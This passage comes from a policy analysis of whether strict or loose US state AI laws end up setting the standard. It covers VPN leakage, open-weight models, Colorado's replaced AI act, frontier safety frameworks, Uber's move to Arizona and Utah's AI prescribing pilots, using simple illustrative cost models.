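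Companies have withheld face-matching features for longer. Illinois and Texas both require consent before a company captures a person's face geometry, and Illinois lets individuals sue. In 2018 Google offered a feature that matched users' selfies to portraits in museums, but not in those two states. In 2022 Meta turned off some of its face filters in both. Because the rest of each app still works, the companies lose few customers and users have little reason to look for a way around the block.

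A Mississippi law required platforms to verify every user's age and get parental consent for minors, with fines of up to $10,000. After the Supreme Court declined to pause the law in August 2025, Bluesky blocked everyone in the state, according to Mississippi Today's *Bluesky blocks access in Mississippi* (2025). The journaling site Dreamwidth also blocked the state, the digital-rights group EFF (2025) reported. In a post quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Bluesky’s Mississippi Exit Highlights Cost of Age Verification*, Bluesky said that age checks create "costs that can easily overwhelm smaller providers."

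In December Bluesky ended its block for Mississippi adults but kept minors out, Mississippi Today reported. It had already chosen age checks over a block in South Dakota and Wyoming. A firm that leaves a state may therefore stay out only until it can afford to comply. Until then, the law gives an advantage to bigger platforms, which can pay for compliance immediately.

No company appears to have been reported as withdrawing a chatbot from a state because of the 2026 chatbot laws, though it may be too early for that. Tobey and colleagues counted only three companion-chatbot laws in effect in September, in New York, California and Hawaii, and the other nine were due to start in 2027. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) points out in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* that the new New York law will require companies to either drop the restricted features for New Yorkers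 or establish that a user is an adult. Small firms without an age-checking system have the most reason to drop the features or leave, as Bluesky did.

### Downloaded models

Every route described so far involves a company that runs the model. But anyone with a large enough computer can run their own copy of an open-weight model. These models are now nearly as capable as the best closed ones, which only their developers control.

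Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's test score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in an October 2026 study listed on its *Open-weight models* page. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models. Both estimates predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, so the current gap may be smaller.

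Suppose a state barred hosted chatbots, which run on a company's computers, from helping to find security flaws in software. If the best closed model gained a new ability of this kind in January, anyone could download a model with the same ability by about July or August, based on Epoch AI's estimate. The rule would only delay access by about half a year, but the delay could be worthwhile because software makers can use the time to fix flaws. Hackers and their victims also need not be in the state that passed the rule.

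The gap between open and frontier models hardly matters for companion chatbots, because open models that anyone can already download are good enough at flattering users and remembering earlier conversations.

Model size is a bigger obstacle for now. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1,500 gigabytes, and a top gaming graphics card holds 32. A teenager would need about 47 such cards, costing around $100,000. Smaller models do run on one card, and in 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best of these matched frontier models from six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that developers may tune small models to do well on particular tests, so the real lag could be longer.

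Most people who want the largest open models will therefore use a copy on a company's servers. If that company is in the United States, a state can enforce its laws against it as it can against any other app maker. So the open-weight use that no state can practically police is the use of smaller models on people's own machines. New York's chatbot law penalizes companies, and officials would have to search laptops to enforce a rule against users.

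The frontier acts still require a developer such as Amazon to publish a safety framework, wherever people run its model. But even with a framework, the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Federal policy does not fill the gap either. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary review program did not yet cover open models.

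### When is it worth crossing?

A simple model shows why online leakage should differ from leakage across a cannabis border. A user gets around the rule if *v*, the monthly value of the restricted feature to them, is greater than *c*, the monthly cost of getting around it in money, time and bother. Both are measured in dollars.

Suppose users' values are spread evenly between $0 and $20. For cannabis, *c* rises with distance from the border, say by 50 cents a mile. Suppose also that the state extends 200 miles from the border and its users are spread evenly across it. Ten miles from the border, crossing costs $5, so the three quarters of users who value it at more than $5 switch. At 40 miles or more, crossing costs at least $20 and nobody switches. The 40-mile strip along the border holds a fifth of the state's users, and half of them switch, so 10 percent of the state's users switch.

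Suppose that online, *c* is $8 everywhere, made up of $5 for a VPN and $3 for the inconvenience. Then the 60 percent of users in every town who value the feature at more than $8 switch, so switching isn't concentrated near the border. The rule is as weak in Buffalo as in Manhattan, whereas Idaho's cannabis ban probably had more effect on people who lived far from Washington's stores than on those who lived near them.

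The net effect of the rule also depends on who switches. If the feature harms every user equally, the share of harm the rule prevents equals the share of users who stay. But the feature may do the most harm to the people who value a companion chatbot most. If harm is proportional to *v*, the 40 percent of users who stay account for only 16 percent of the harm, since (8/20)² = 0.16.

| | Cost rises with distance | Same cost everywhere |
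|---|---|---|
| Cost of crossing | 50 cents per mile from the border | $8 |
| Users who switch | 10%, all within 40 miles | 60%, throughout the state |
| Harm prevented if the feature harms all users equally | 90% | 40% |
| Harm prevented if harm is proportional to value | 87% | 16% |

The rule can even increase total harm. Suppose a third of the online switchers go to an overseas provider whose product is twice as harmful, while the rest use a VPN to reach the original one. If harm is equal across users, the rule still prevents 20 percent of the total, because the extra harm to the 20 percent of users who moved overseas cancels half the gain. If harm is proportional to value, those who moved account for 28 percent of the original harm, and because their harm doubles, the total rises by 12 percent.

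These numbers are invented, but we can do a similar calculation with the adult-site results. About 10 of every 100 hours ended, and another 10 moved to sites that ignored the laws. If an hour on those sites does twice as much harm as an hour on a site that complies, the two effects cancel out. We don't know whether it does.

### Small obstacles and business customers

The model probably overstates leakage, because many users barely value the feature they lose. A teenager who uses a chatbot for chemistry homework will not miss flattery. If half of all users placed no value on the feature and the rest had values spread as before, only 30 percent would switch.

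Small obstacles also deter people who could easily overcome them. VPNs and free alternatives were available to everyone in the Comscore panel, yet a fifth of the viewing on restricted sites ended. In Britain, daily users of VPN apps doubled to about 1.5 million when the new age checks began and fell back to 900,000 by November 2025, according to regulator figures that BMG Research cites. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free access to a tool for getting past China's internet censorship. They reported in 2019 that access alone did not lead the students to read politically sensitive news, which many had little interest in reading.

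A small increase in the cost of switching can therefore prevent much more harm. If *c* in the example rises from $8 to $14, the share of users who switch falls from 60 to 30 percent, and the share of harm prevented rises from 16 to 49 percent, assuming harm is proportional to value. But the users who still switch are the most determined, and may be the ones a state most wants to protect. Among children in the British survey who had bypassed an age check, 64 percent of VPN users said they had then seen harmful content, compared with 43 percent of the others. Older children are more likely to use VPNs, which explains only part of the difference.

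Business customers have much less reason to cross state borders. A Denver landlord who uses software to score applicants must notify them under Colorado's law because the apartment is in Colorado, so using a VPN wouldn't remove the obligation. A bank or hospital buys AI under a contract that lists its address, and employees who disguised their location could expose it to fines and lawsuits for little benefit. In the model, *v* is small and *c* is large.

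Businesses can still avoid a rule without pretending to be elsewhere. New York City employers, for example, can decide that the city's hiring law doesn't cover their software. Businesses are likely to avoid laws like Colorado's far more by deciding that their software isn't covered than by pretending to be in another state.

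## Will the loosest state or the strictest state set the standard in practice?

A New York teenager can use a VPN to reach a looser version of a chatbot only if the company still offers one. If every company built its chatbot to New York's rules and sold that version everywhere, connecting through New Jersey wouldn't help her. She wouldn't need the VPN at all if companies could choose to be governed by New Jersey's law instead. Lawyers and economists have argued since the 1970s about which outcome to expect when states regulate the same firms differently.

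### Delaware and Nebraska

William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, made the classic argument that the loosest state sets the standard in a 1974 *Yale Law Journal* article about Delaware. An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever its offices and customers are. Courts apply that state's law to disputes between the company's managers and shareholders, and the state collects yearly fees from the company. Cary argued that Delaware had won those fees by favoring managers, who choose where to incorporate, over shareholders, and that other states had loosened their laws to keep up. He called this a "race for the bottom" and wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

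In *Marquette v. First of Omaha* (1978), the Supreme Court gave banks a similar choice by holding unanimously that federal banking law let a national bank charge out-of-state customers the interest its home state allowed. Minnesota capped interest on credit card balances at 12 percent a year, while Nebraska allowed 18 percent on the first $1,000. A Minnesotan who owed $1,000 for a year on a card from an Omaha bank therefore paid $180 instead of $120. Minnesota kept its cap, but it no longer protected residents who borrowed from Omaha. South Dakota removed its own cap in 1980, and Citibank moved its card business there the next year.

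In both cases, which state's law applied depended on a fact the company controlled, and the company didn't have to give up customers to change it. The Omaha bank kept its Minnesota cardholders. Most state AI laws apply wherever a company has users, so a chatbot company that moved to South Dakota would still be subject to New York's law unless it gave up its New York users.

### Two objections to the race

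Ralph Winter, a Yale law professor, replied to Cary in 1977 that if Delaware law let managers cheat shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would then raise money on worse terms, and their managers could lose their jobs in a takeover. So managers have a reason to choose a state whose law investors trust, and Delaware may have won with the best law rather than the loosest. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that the advantage had disappeared by the late 1990s.

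Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, made a broader objection in 1992, writing about pollution. A state that lets in a dirty factory gets jobs and taxes, but its own residents breathe the smoke. If the state weighs these benefits against the harm, he argued, competition for factories leads it to the rules its residents want, much as competition among shops leads to the prices buyers want. Even if the competition were harmful, federal minimums on pollution might not end it, because states could compete by cutting taxes or worker protections instead. Revesz made an exception for smoke that blows into another state, where the people harmed have no say in the rules.

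Both objections give little support to loose AI laws. Winter's argument applies only when a buyer sees the risk and pays less because of it. A rejected tenant did not choose the landlord's scoring software, and the victims of a cyberattack did not buy the model that helped the attacker. Revesz's exception covers most of the risks that the frontier acts address, since a model that a company offers only in Texas could help someone attack a hospital in Ohio. His defense of competition applies better where the benefits and the harm stay in one place, as they mostly do with test cars and data centers.

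### California's cars

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described a race toward stricter standards, which he called the California effect. Federal law let only California set stricter emission limits for new cars than the national ones. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's limits, and in 1990 it tightened the national standard to roughly California's level while letting California go further. Manufacturers built cleaner cars to keep California's buyers, which gave them less reason to oppose the same rule elsewhere and some reason to want competitors to face it. But the effect depended on Congress as well as the market, because other states needed its permission to copy California.

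Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School later used the European Union as an example to identify five conditions under which the market alone is enough to spread a jurisdiction's strict rules. According to *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers rather than capital. The product must also be indivisible, meaning that a company can't cheaply make one version for the strict market and another for everyone else.

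California has a large market, and its AI laws mostly apply based on where users are, and users rarely move to get a different chatbot. So the condition that varies most between AI laws is divisibility, or how easily a company can offer different versions of its product in different states. The ban on interstate shipping already splits cannabis products by state, whereas an AI company has to decide whether splitting its product is worth the trouble.

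### Three choices for a company

A company facing a strict rule in one state can follow the rule everywhere, make two versions or leave the state. Let *P* be its yearly profit on the product nationwide and *s* the strict state's share of that profit. Let *d* be the fraction of profit it loses wherever it follows the rule, *K* the fixed cost of complying at all, such as lawyers and reports, and *V* the cost of keeping a second version. The costs are:

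- follow the rule everywhere: *K* + *dP*
- make two versions: *K* + *V* + *sdP*
- leave the state: *sP*

A company earns more by selling two versions than one when *V*, the cost of the second version, is less than (1 − *s*)*dP*, the profit it would lose by following the strict state's rule in the other states. Leaving the strict state is most profitable when the profit earned there is smaller than the cost of either alternative.

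Suppose a company makes $1 billion a year in profit from a chatbot, a tenth of it in the strict state. Suppose first that the state requires developers to remove detailed virology from a model's training data. Filtering and checking the data would cost $20 million a year. The model would also become slightly less useful to scientists, which would reduce profit by 1 percent wherever the company sold it. Making a separate version for the strict state would require a second training run, at $300 million a year.

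Suppose instead that the state bars the chatbot from remembering personal details between conversations. The memory feature brings in 8 percent of the company's profit. Legal work costs $1 million a year, and software that switches memory off for users in the state costs $2 million.

| Cost per year, in millions | Rule on training data | Rule on a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule everywhere | $30 | $81 |
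| Make two versions | $321 | $11 |
| Leave the state | $100 | $100 |

The company filters its training data for the whole country but turns off memory only in the strict state. The training rule costs more to obey inside the state, but its effects spread to other states because the company would have to pay for another model to undo the filtering there.

The strict state's influence is limited in both cases. The company would leave the state if the training rule cost more than 8 percent of profit. It would never train a second version, because leaving is cheaper. The memory rule would spread nationwide only if memory earned the company less than about $2.2 million a year. A feature that few people value may therefore disappear everywhere after one state bans it, while a popular one survives in the other states.

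The answer also depends on the company's size. If the company earned $10 million instead of $1 billion, with the same percentages and the same fixed costs for the memory rule, leaving the state would cost $1 million, dropping the feature everywhere would cost $1.8 million, and making two versions would cost about $3.1 million. It would therefore leave, much as Bluesky left Mississippi for a few months.

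Even if more states adopted the same memory rule and together held 40 percent of the market, two versions would still cost less than one ($35 million compared with $81 million). Adding states with different rules would matter more, because 40 versions at $2 million each would cost about as much as the feature earns. The prediction that companies will build to the strictest standard is therefore most plausible when states' rules on features differ in many small ways.

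The model leaves out lawsuits, bad publicity and a company's guess about what other states will do. A company that expects twenty states to ban a feature may drop it after the first ban.

### Who sets the standard for frontier developers?

The frontier acts come closest to the training example because a safety framework is hard to divide by state. A framework published for California is also available in Texas, so a company would save nothing by trying to withhold it elsewhere. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with European privacy law.

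Developers' documents fit that prediction. Anthropic published a framework for complying with California's SB 53 in December 2025. OpenAI (2026) released one on May 28 for both California's act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes OpenAI's framework as designed for the three states' laws, though OpenAI's announcement mentions only California among them.

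The strictest influence on OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* may be European. The framework covers harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the European rules cover manipulation, while the state acts do not include it among their catastrophic risks.

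This is still weak evidence that state law changed how companies build models. Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety policies in 2023, two years before SB 53, and OpenAI describes its own policy as going beyond current legal requirements in places. CSIS found that the bills that became law mirrored industry practice, while the more demanding ones failed. Newsom vetoed the 2024 California bill, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the later bills revived that requirement. Legislators included independent evaluation in early versions of New York's RAISE Act and added it to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it from both. The states mostly required what the largest developers were already doing, so this is a much less strict version of the California effect.

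The companies helped choose that level. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told POLITICO in May that the company wanted large states to copy one another's laws and so "de facto create a national standard," an approach he calls "reverse federalism." OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June, asked Congress to turn the states' common template into federal law. By September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) had also called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acts. Like Vogel's carmakers, a developer that already publishes a framework loses little when its competitors must do the same, and a common moderate rule makes a stricter one less likely.

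The standard has moved in both directions. New York's legislature passed a stricter act than California's, and Governor Hochul had it cut back to match. Illinois then added the audit requirement, with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Terms.Law (2026), a lawyer's commentary, calls this a "ratchet," in which each state adds to the last, and reports that Massachusetts is debating whether to go further than Illinois. One addition after one retreat is little evidence for that pattern. CSIS lists a Michigan bill that would also require outside evaluation, but the bill was far from passing when CSIS finished its analysis in June.

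Terms.Law also describes how contracts could extend the rules to companies that the acts exempt. Large businesses that buy AI have started asking smaller suppliers for a published risk framework, outside verification and prompt incident reports, although the commentary gives no figures on how many do.

### Features a company can switch off

Companies that can offer different versions of a product in different places usually do. EFF reported that Amazon's Ring planned a doorbell-camera feature that recognizes familiar faces but told reporters it would not offer it in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon. All three have biometric privacy laws that companies take seriously. People elsewhere can buy the feature, and it will scan the faces of some passersby who never agreed to it. The Illinois law has almost no effect on this scanning in other states such as Indiana.

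After paying $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over its photo-tagging tool, Facebook shut down the face recognition system behind the tool in 2021 for users everywhere, not just in Illinois. A strict state can therefore sometimes end a feature nationwide, even one that a company could turn off in that state alone, if private lawsuits make the feature expensive enough and it has become an embarrassment. Facebook also cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the shutdown can't be attributed to Illinois alone.

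A company can also challenge the rule in court. Minnesota banned AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photos, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, from August 1, 2026. Elon Musk's xAI sued five days before the ban began. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. The ruling left open whether the First Amendment protects such a tool, so other states can't yet be confident their own bans would survive.

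#### When no state is the strictest

For software that makes decisions about people, a company may not be able to identify a strictest state at all. California's privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them:

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses above certain size or data thresholds, such as about $28 million in revenue | Organizations of any size, including nonprofits |
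| Software covered | Only if it substantially replaces human judgment | Also if it materially influences a human decision |
| Main right | Opt out of the software, or appeal to a person who can overturn the result | Explanation and human review after a bad outcome |

An employer whose recruiters read every application and can overrule the software's score falls outside California's rules but may well fall under Colorado's. An employer that lets software reject people by itself faces more demanding duties in California than in Colorado. A single process that satisfied both states would need Colorado's broad coverage and California's opt-out, so it would be stricter than either law alone. Most employers can avoid using such a process by sorting applicants by the state where the job is.

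### What happened to Colorado's law

Colorado passed the strictest state law on automated decisions and never enforced it. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 on May 17, 2024, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). The act required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, even unintentional, in decisions such as hiring and lending. Users also had to assess the software's impact and run a risk-management program. Polis signed the act with doubts and publicly invited legislators to revise it, LexBlog notes.

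Few other states followed Colorado. Connecticut's governor stopped a similar bill in 2024 by threatening a veto, and Virginia's governor vetoed another in March 2025. Colorado legislators tried to amend their act that spring but failed. Polis backed the ten-year federal ban on state AI rules, while the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, opposed it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. In a special session in August 2025, legislators delayed the act's effective date from February to June 30, 2026.

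The Colorado act then came under federal pressure. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that President Trump's December 2025 executive order named it as an example of excessive state regulation. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block the act, and on April 24 the Justice Department (2026) joined the suit. The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it pushed companies to adjust results by race and sex and exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

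By then a task force of technology companies, business groups and labor organizations, which Polis had convened late in 2025, was finishing a replacement. Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on May 1. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly, and Polis signed it on May 14. Its Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, called it a bill "that nobody's happy with, but everyone can live with," ArcaMax reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law replaced the duty of reasonable care with requirements for notice, documentation and human review.

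Even the narrower law may have little force in January. Under an April 27 order that all sides accepted, the attorney general may not start enforcement or even an investigation under the 2024 act or any replacement passed in the same session. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that this pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a request for an injunction, which xAI can file until 28 days after Colorado finishes its rules. The order also protects conduct during the pause, so as written it would stop Colorado from ever penalizing a company for what it does in early January. The repeal of the provisions that xAI challenged may make the suit moot, but the docket showed no order lifting the pause as of mid-November.

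The attorney general's office has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. For a while, a rejected tenant in Denver may depend on the landlord's goodwill nearly as much as one in Dallas.

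Colorado's loosening of its law fits the theory of a race to the bottom poorly, despite the resemblance. Colorado was not matching a rival state that was taking its companies, and a company that left would still have owed the same duties to Colorado applicants. The pressure came from businesses that would have had to comply, from a governor who disliked state-by-state rules and, late in the process, from the federal government. Colorado also had to defend its approach largely alone, while California, New York and Illinois could point to one another's nearly identical acts when developers complained.

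### Texas and Utah

The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits Trump's December 2025 order with narrowing AI legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but Texas narrowed its bill before the order. The original bill, filed in December 2024, would have imposed duties much like Colorado's. Its sponsor replaced it with a far narrower one in March 2025, and the governor signed that version in June. The Texas legislature held no regular session in 2026. In early 2025, Utah also narrowed its 2024 law on disclosing the use of AI.

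The order's influence is easier to see in Utah. In February 2026 the White House wrote to legislators there opposing a bill that would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, and the bill died that session. Its sponsor was a Republican in a Republican state, where a letter from a Republican White House probably mattered more than it would have in New York or Illinois. If federal pressure works mainly on friendly states, it will widen the gap between strict and loose states.

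### Uber in Arizona

The clearest American case of a company moving AI work to a looser state is Uber's transfer of self-driving cars from California to Arizona. On December 14, 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco. California required a $150 permit for such tests, and twenty companies had one. Uber argued that it needed none because a person behind the wheel was monitoring each car. A week later the state revoked the registrations of Uber's sixteen cars, and Uber trucked them to Arizona. Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them and contrasted Arizona's "wide open roads" with California's regulation.

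On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but that its software never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and the board named her distraction as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash.

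California's permit might not have saved Herzberg, because it did not stop a driver from looking at a phone. Uber got one in March 2017 and resumed testing in San Francisco while continuing in Arizona. But California also required companies to report how often a person had to take over from the software. Arizona did not, so officials in Phoenix knew less about how well the cars were driving.

Uber could choose its regulator because the rule applied where the cars drove. It lost no customers by leaving California because it was testing a product, not selling one. Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues describe a second step in *The Future of AI Is in the States*, in which companies start in a favorable state and then press other states to change their rules to match. They expect this to produce a race to the bottom or to the top, depending on the case. The benefits and harms of testing in Arizona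 fell mostly on Arizonans, which is the situation Revesz defended, though Herzberg had not agreed to the risk.

For language models, the nearest equivalent is training and using a model only in a state without a frontier act, beyond the reach of New York's law. No developer is known to have done this to avoid a state law, and the current duties are too light to justify moving a laboratory. A state ban on certain experiments would give developers a stronger reason to move.

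### Sandboxes and Utah's prescribing pilots

States also compete by offering waivers, as Utah and Texas do through their sandboxes. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns of "sandbox arbitrage" in Europe, where companies could look for the national program that interprets the same EU law most conveniently for them. Europe's AI sandboxes cannot relax that law, so the American ones can offer companies more. Ahern notes that sandboxes for financial technology were associated with more venture investment, but that there is little research on whether they work.

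*The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, an opinion article in the Stanford Review, predicts that states competing for AI investment will "slash regulations to attract companies." A regulatory sandbox is a poor way to attract them, because its waivers apply only within the state, as Utah's prescribing pilots show.

In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement that lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs without a doctor's decision in each case. The list excludes drugs for attention disorders and painkillers with a risk of abuse. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. On October 5 a second pilot began, which lets Nolla Health's AI write new prescriptions for acne. *Becker's Hospital Review* reported that month that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then check prescriptions after they are issued,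 up to the 500th patient, and review a weekly sample after that.

Doctronic's service is for people in Utah, and its website checks that a user is physically in the state before offering a renewal. Nolla's legal position doesn't depend on what its website checks, because Utah can waive only its own rules. States generally treat medical care as happening where the patient is. If either company's AI prescribed for someone at home in Boise, Idaho's medical regulators could treat that as practicing medicine without a license.

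Some leakage is still possible. A person in Boise could use a VPN to appear to be in Salt Lake City, but sending the prescription to an Idaho pharmacy would reveal their location. Someone in southern Idaho could drive to Utah, use the service and collect the medicine there. A Utah patient on vacation in Las Vegas is a harder case, because a Nevada pharmacist would have to decide whether a renewal that no physician reviewed is valid there. The stakes are low for acne cream and most renewals, since many people can already get both from an online doctor.

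The pilots are more likely to affect other states by example. If Utah reports few errors and lower costs, legislators elsewhere can copy the program without gathering their own evidence. Such copying would be closer to Oates's laboratory federalism than to a race to the bottom, if Utah also publishes the errors.

### Should California decide for Texas?

Critics of state AI laws worry mainly about the strictest state. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, told a House subcommittee that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." Thierer is a fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation. He argues that states stop being laboratories when one or two large ones in effect set the rule for everyone. He quotes a 1997 article by the law professor Dan Burk, who warned that no state could then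 try a lower level of regulation.

Others make the same point about particular laws. In Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute cites California's rules on automated decisions as an example of one state forcing national companies to redesign their products. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute expects any comprehensive California law to become the national standard because of the state's market and the number of AI companies based there. Some Democratic governors have similar worries. Hochul said in September 2025 that a different set of rules in each state was not "a model for inspiring innovation," and signed the RAISE Act three months later.

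The complaint is strongest for rules on training. If California required developers to filter training data, Texans would get the filtered model without having voted for the officials who required it, and Texas could not undo the filtering for its own residents. But no state has such a rule, and the frontier acts mostly require companies to publish and follow plans that the largest companies already had. Chilson's example is also weak, because California's rules exclude software that only assists a human decision, and employers can apply the rules by location.

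The critics also tend to count only one direction of influence. If California does nothing, Californians live with models built under Texas's rules, which they didn't vote for either. When a company can offer only one version, some states' residents will get a rule they didn't choose, whichever state prevails. That is an argument for a national decision, but not for a loose national rule.

### A forecast by type of rule

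These forecasts assume that Congress passes no preemption law and that courts leave the state acts in force.

| Type of rule | Whose rule will prevail | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents | The shared California, New York and Illinois template, nationwide | High | Large developers already publish one framework for everyone |
| Independent audits | Illinois, for every large developer that sells there, from 2028 | Moderate | Leaving Illinois would cost far more than an audit, but no audit has taken place |
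| Limits on how developers train models | The strictest large state, until the cost makes developers leave | Low to moderate | The model's arithmetic; no state has tried it |
| Popular features that companies can switch off by location | Each state's own rule, weakened by VPNs | High | Google, Meta and Ring withheld face-matching features in a few places |
| Features that earn little | The strictest state | Low | The model's arithmetic |
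| Notices and appeals for jobs, loans and housing | Each state's own rule, as far as the state enforces it | Moderate | Employers can sort decisions by location; Colorado's enforcement is in doubt |
| Costly rules on small companies' products | No common rule, because some companies leave the strict state for a time | Moderate | Bluesky in Mississippi, Ash in Illinois |
| Road tests and other physical trials | The loosest state that has suitable conditions | Moderate | Uber in Arizona, a single case |
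| Models that a company uses only internally | The loosest state, if duties become heavy | Low | No known case |
| Sandbox waivers | Only the state that grants them | High | Utah cannot waive Idaho's medical rules |

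## What can states and Congress do about spillovers?

Nebraska and Oklahoma could not close Colorado's cannabis stores, so they asked the Supreme Court to do it, but the Court refused to hear the case. A strict state is more likely to succeed by regulating what companies sell to its own residents. The Supreme Court upheld an ambitious law of that kind in 2023, and most state AI laws take the same approach. But such a law can't stop residents from getting a less regulated version in another state. A state needs help from other states or Congress to prevent that.

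### Suing the neighbor

Nebraska and Oklahoma sued Colorado in December 2014. They argued that Colorado's program conflicted with the federal ban and that its cannabis was flowing into their states and causing problems for their police, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Permission For Lawsuit Seeking to Invalidate Colorado’s Legalization*. They challenged Colorado's licensing system but not its repeal of criminal penalties, because Congress can't make a state keep a ban. If they had won, Colorado would have lost its licensed stores and their tracking and testing rules, but adults could still have grown six plants each at home. Even more cannabis might then have crossed the border.

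Under federal law, only the Supreme Court may hear a suit between states, but the justices treat these cases as optional. On March 21, 2016, they declined to hear Nebraska and Oklahoma's suit against Colorado and gave no reason. The federal government had advised them to decline, arguing that Colorado had not sent cannabis into other states or authorized anyone to do so, and that the harm came from private buyers and smugglers who were breaking the law.

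Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented in *Nebraska v. Colorado* (2016), doubting that the Supreme Court may turn away a state that has no other court to go to. Nebraska and Oklahoma also tried to join a private lawsuit over Colorado cannabis, but a federal appeals court rejected the attempt in 2017 because only the Supreme Court could hear their claims.

The Supreme Court hears disputes between states over rivers and boundaries. But in 2017 it refused to hear New Mexico's suit against Colorado, according to SCOTUSblog's *New Mexico v. Colorado*. In *Arizona v. California* (2020), it also refused to hear Arizona's complaint about California's policies. Justice Thomas dissented in both cases.

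New York would have a weaker case against New Jersey over chatbots than Nebraska had against Colorado over cannabis, because New Jersey hasn't licensed any chatbots and there is no federal chatbot law for it to conflict with. Suing a neighboring state therefore wouldn't stop people or companies from getting around a strict AI law.

### Regulating what residents buy

In 2018 California voters banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in pens too small to turn around in. California imports nearly all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farms in other states. Farm groups sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

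All nine justices agreed that a state law is not unconstitutional merely because it changes how people do business elsewhere. They disagreed about a test from a 1970 case, *Pike v. Bruce Church*, under which a court strikes down a law if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The producers estimated that the pork rule raised costs by 9.2 percent, or $290 million to $348 million in total. Five justices thought that was a substantial burden. One of them, Amy Coney Barrett, nonetheless voted for California because she thought judges couldn't weigh money against voters' moral objection to cruelty. The other four would have sent the case back for a lower court to weigh the burden against the benefits.

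Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, count six justices in the ruling who wanted to keep the balancing test. A costly law with a less obvious moral or safety purpose could therefore still fail it.

The lead opinion in *Ross* also pointed out that farmers could change all their farms, keep separate herds for California or stop selling there. A chatbot company facing New York's law has the same three choices.

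*Ross* suggests that a state may set conditions on how companies in other states make the products they sell to its residents. California could probably ban in-state sales of models trained on detailed virology data, even if all the training took place in Texas. But it could not forbid a Texas company to sell the same model to customers in Ohio. *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a legal memo for the industry group American Innovators Network, describes a 2025 decision in which the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law that controlled prices in out-of-state sales between drug manufacturers and wholesalers.

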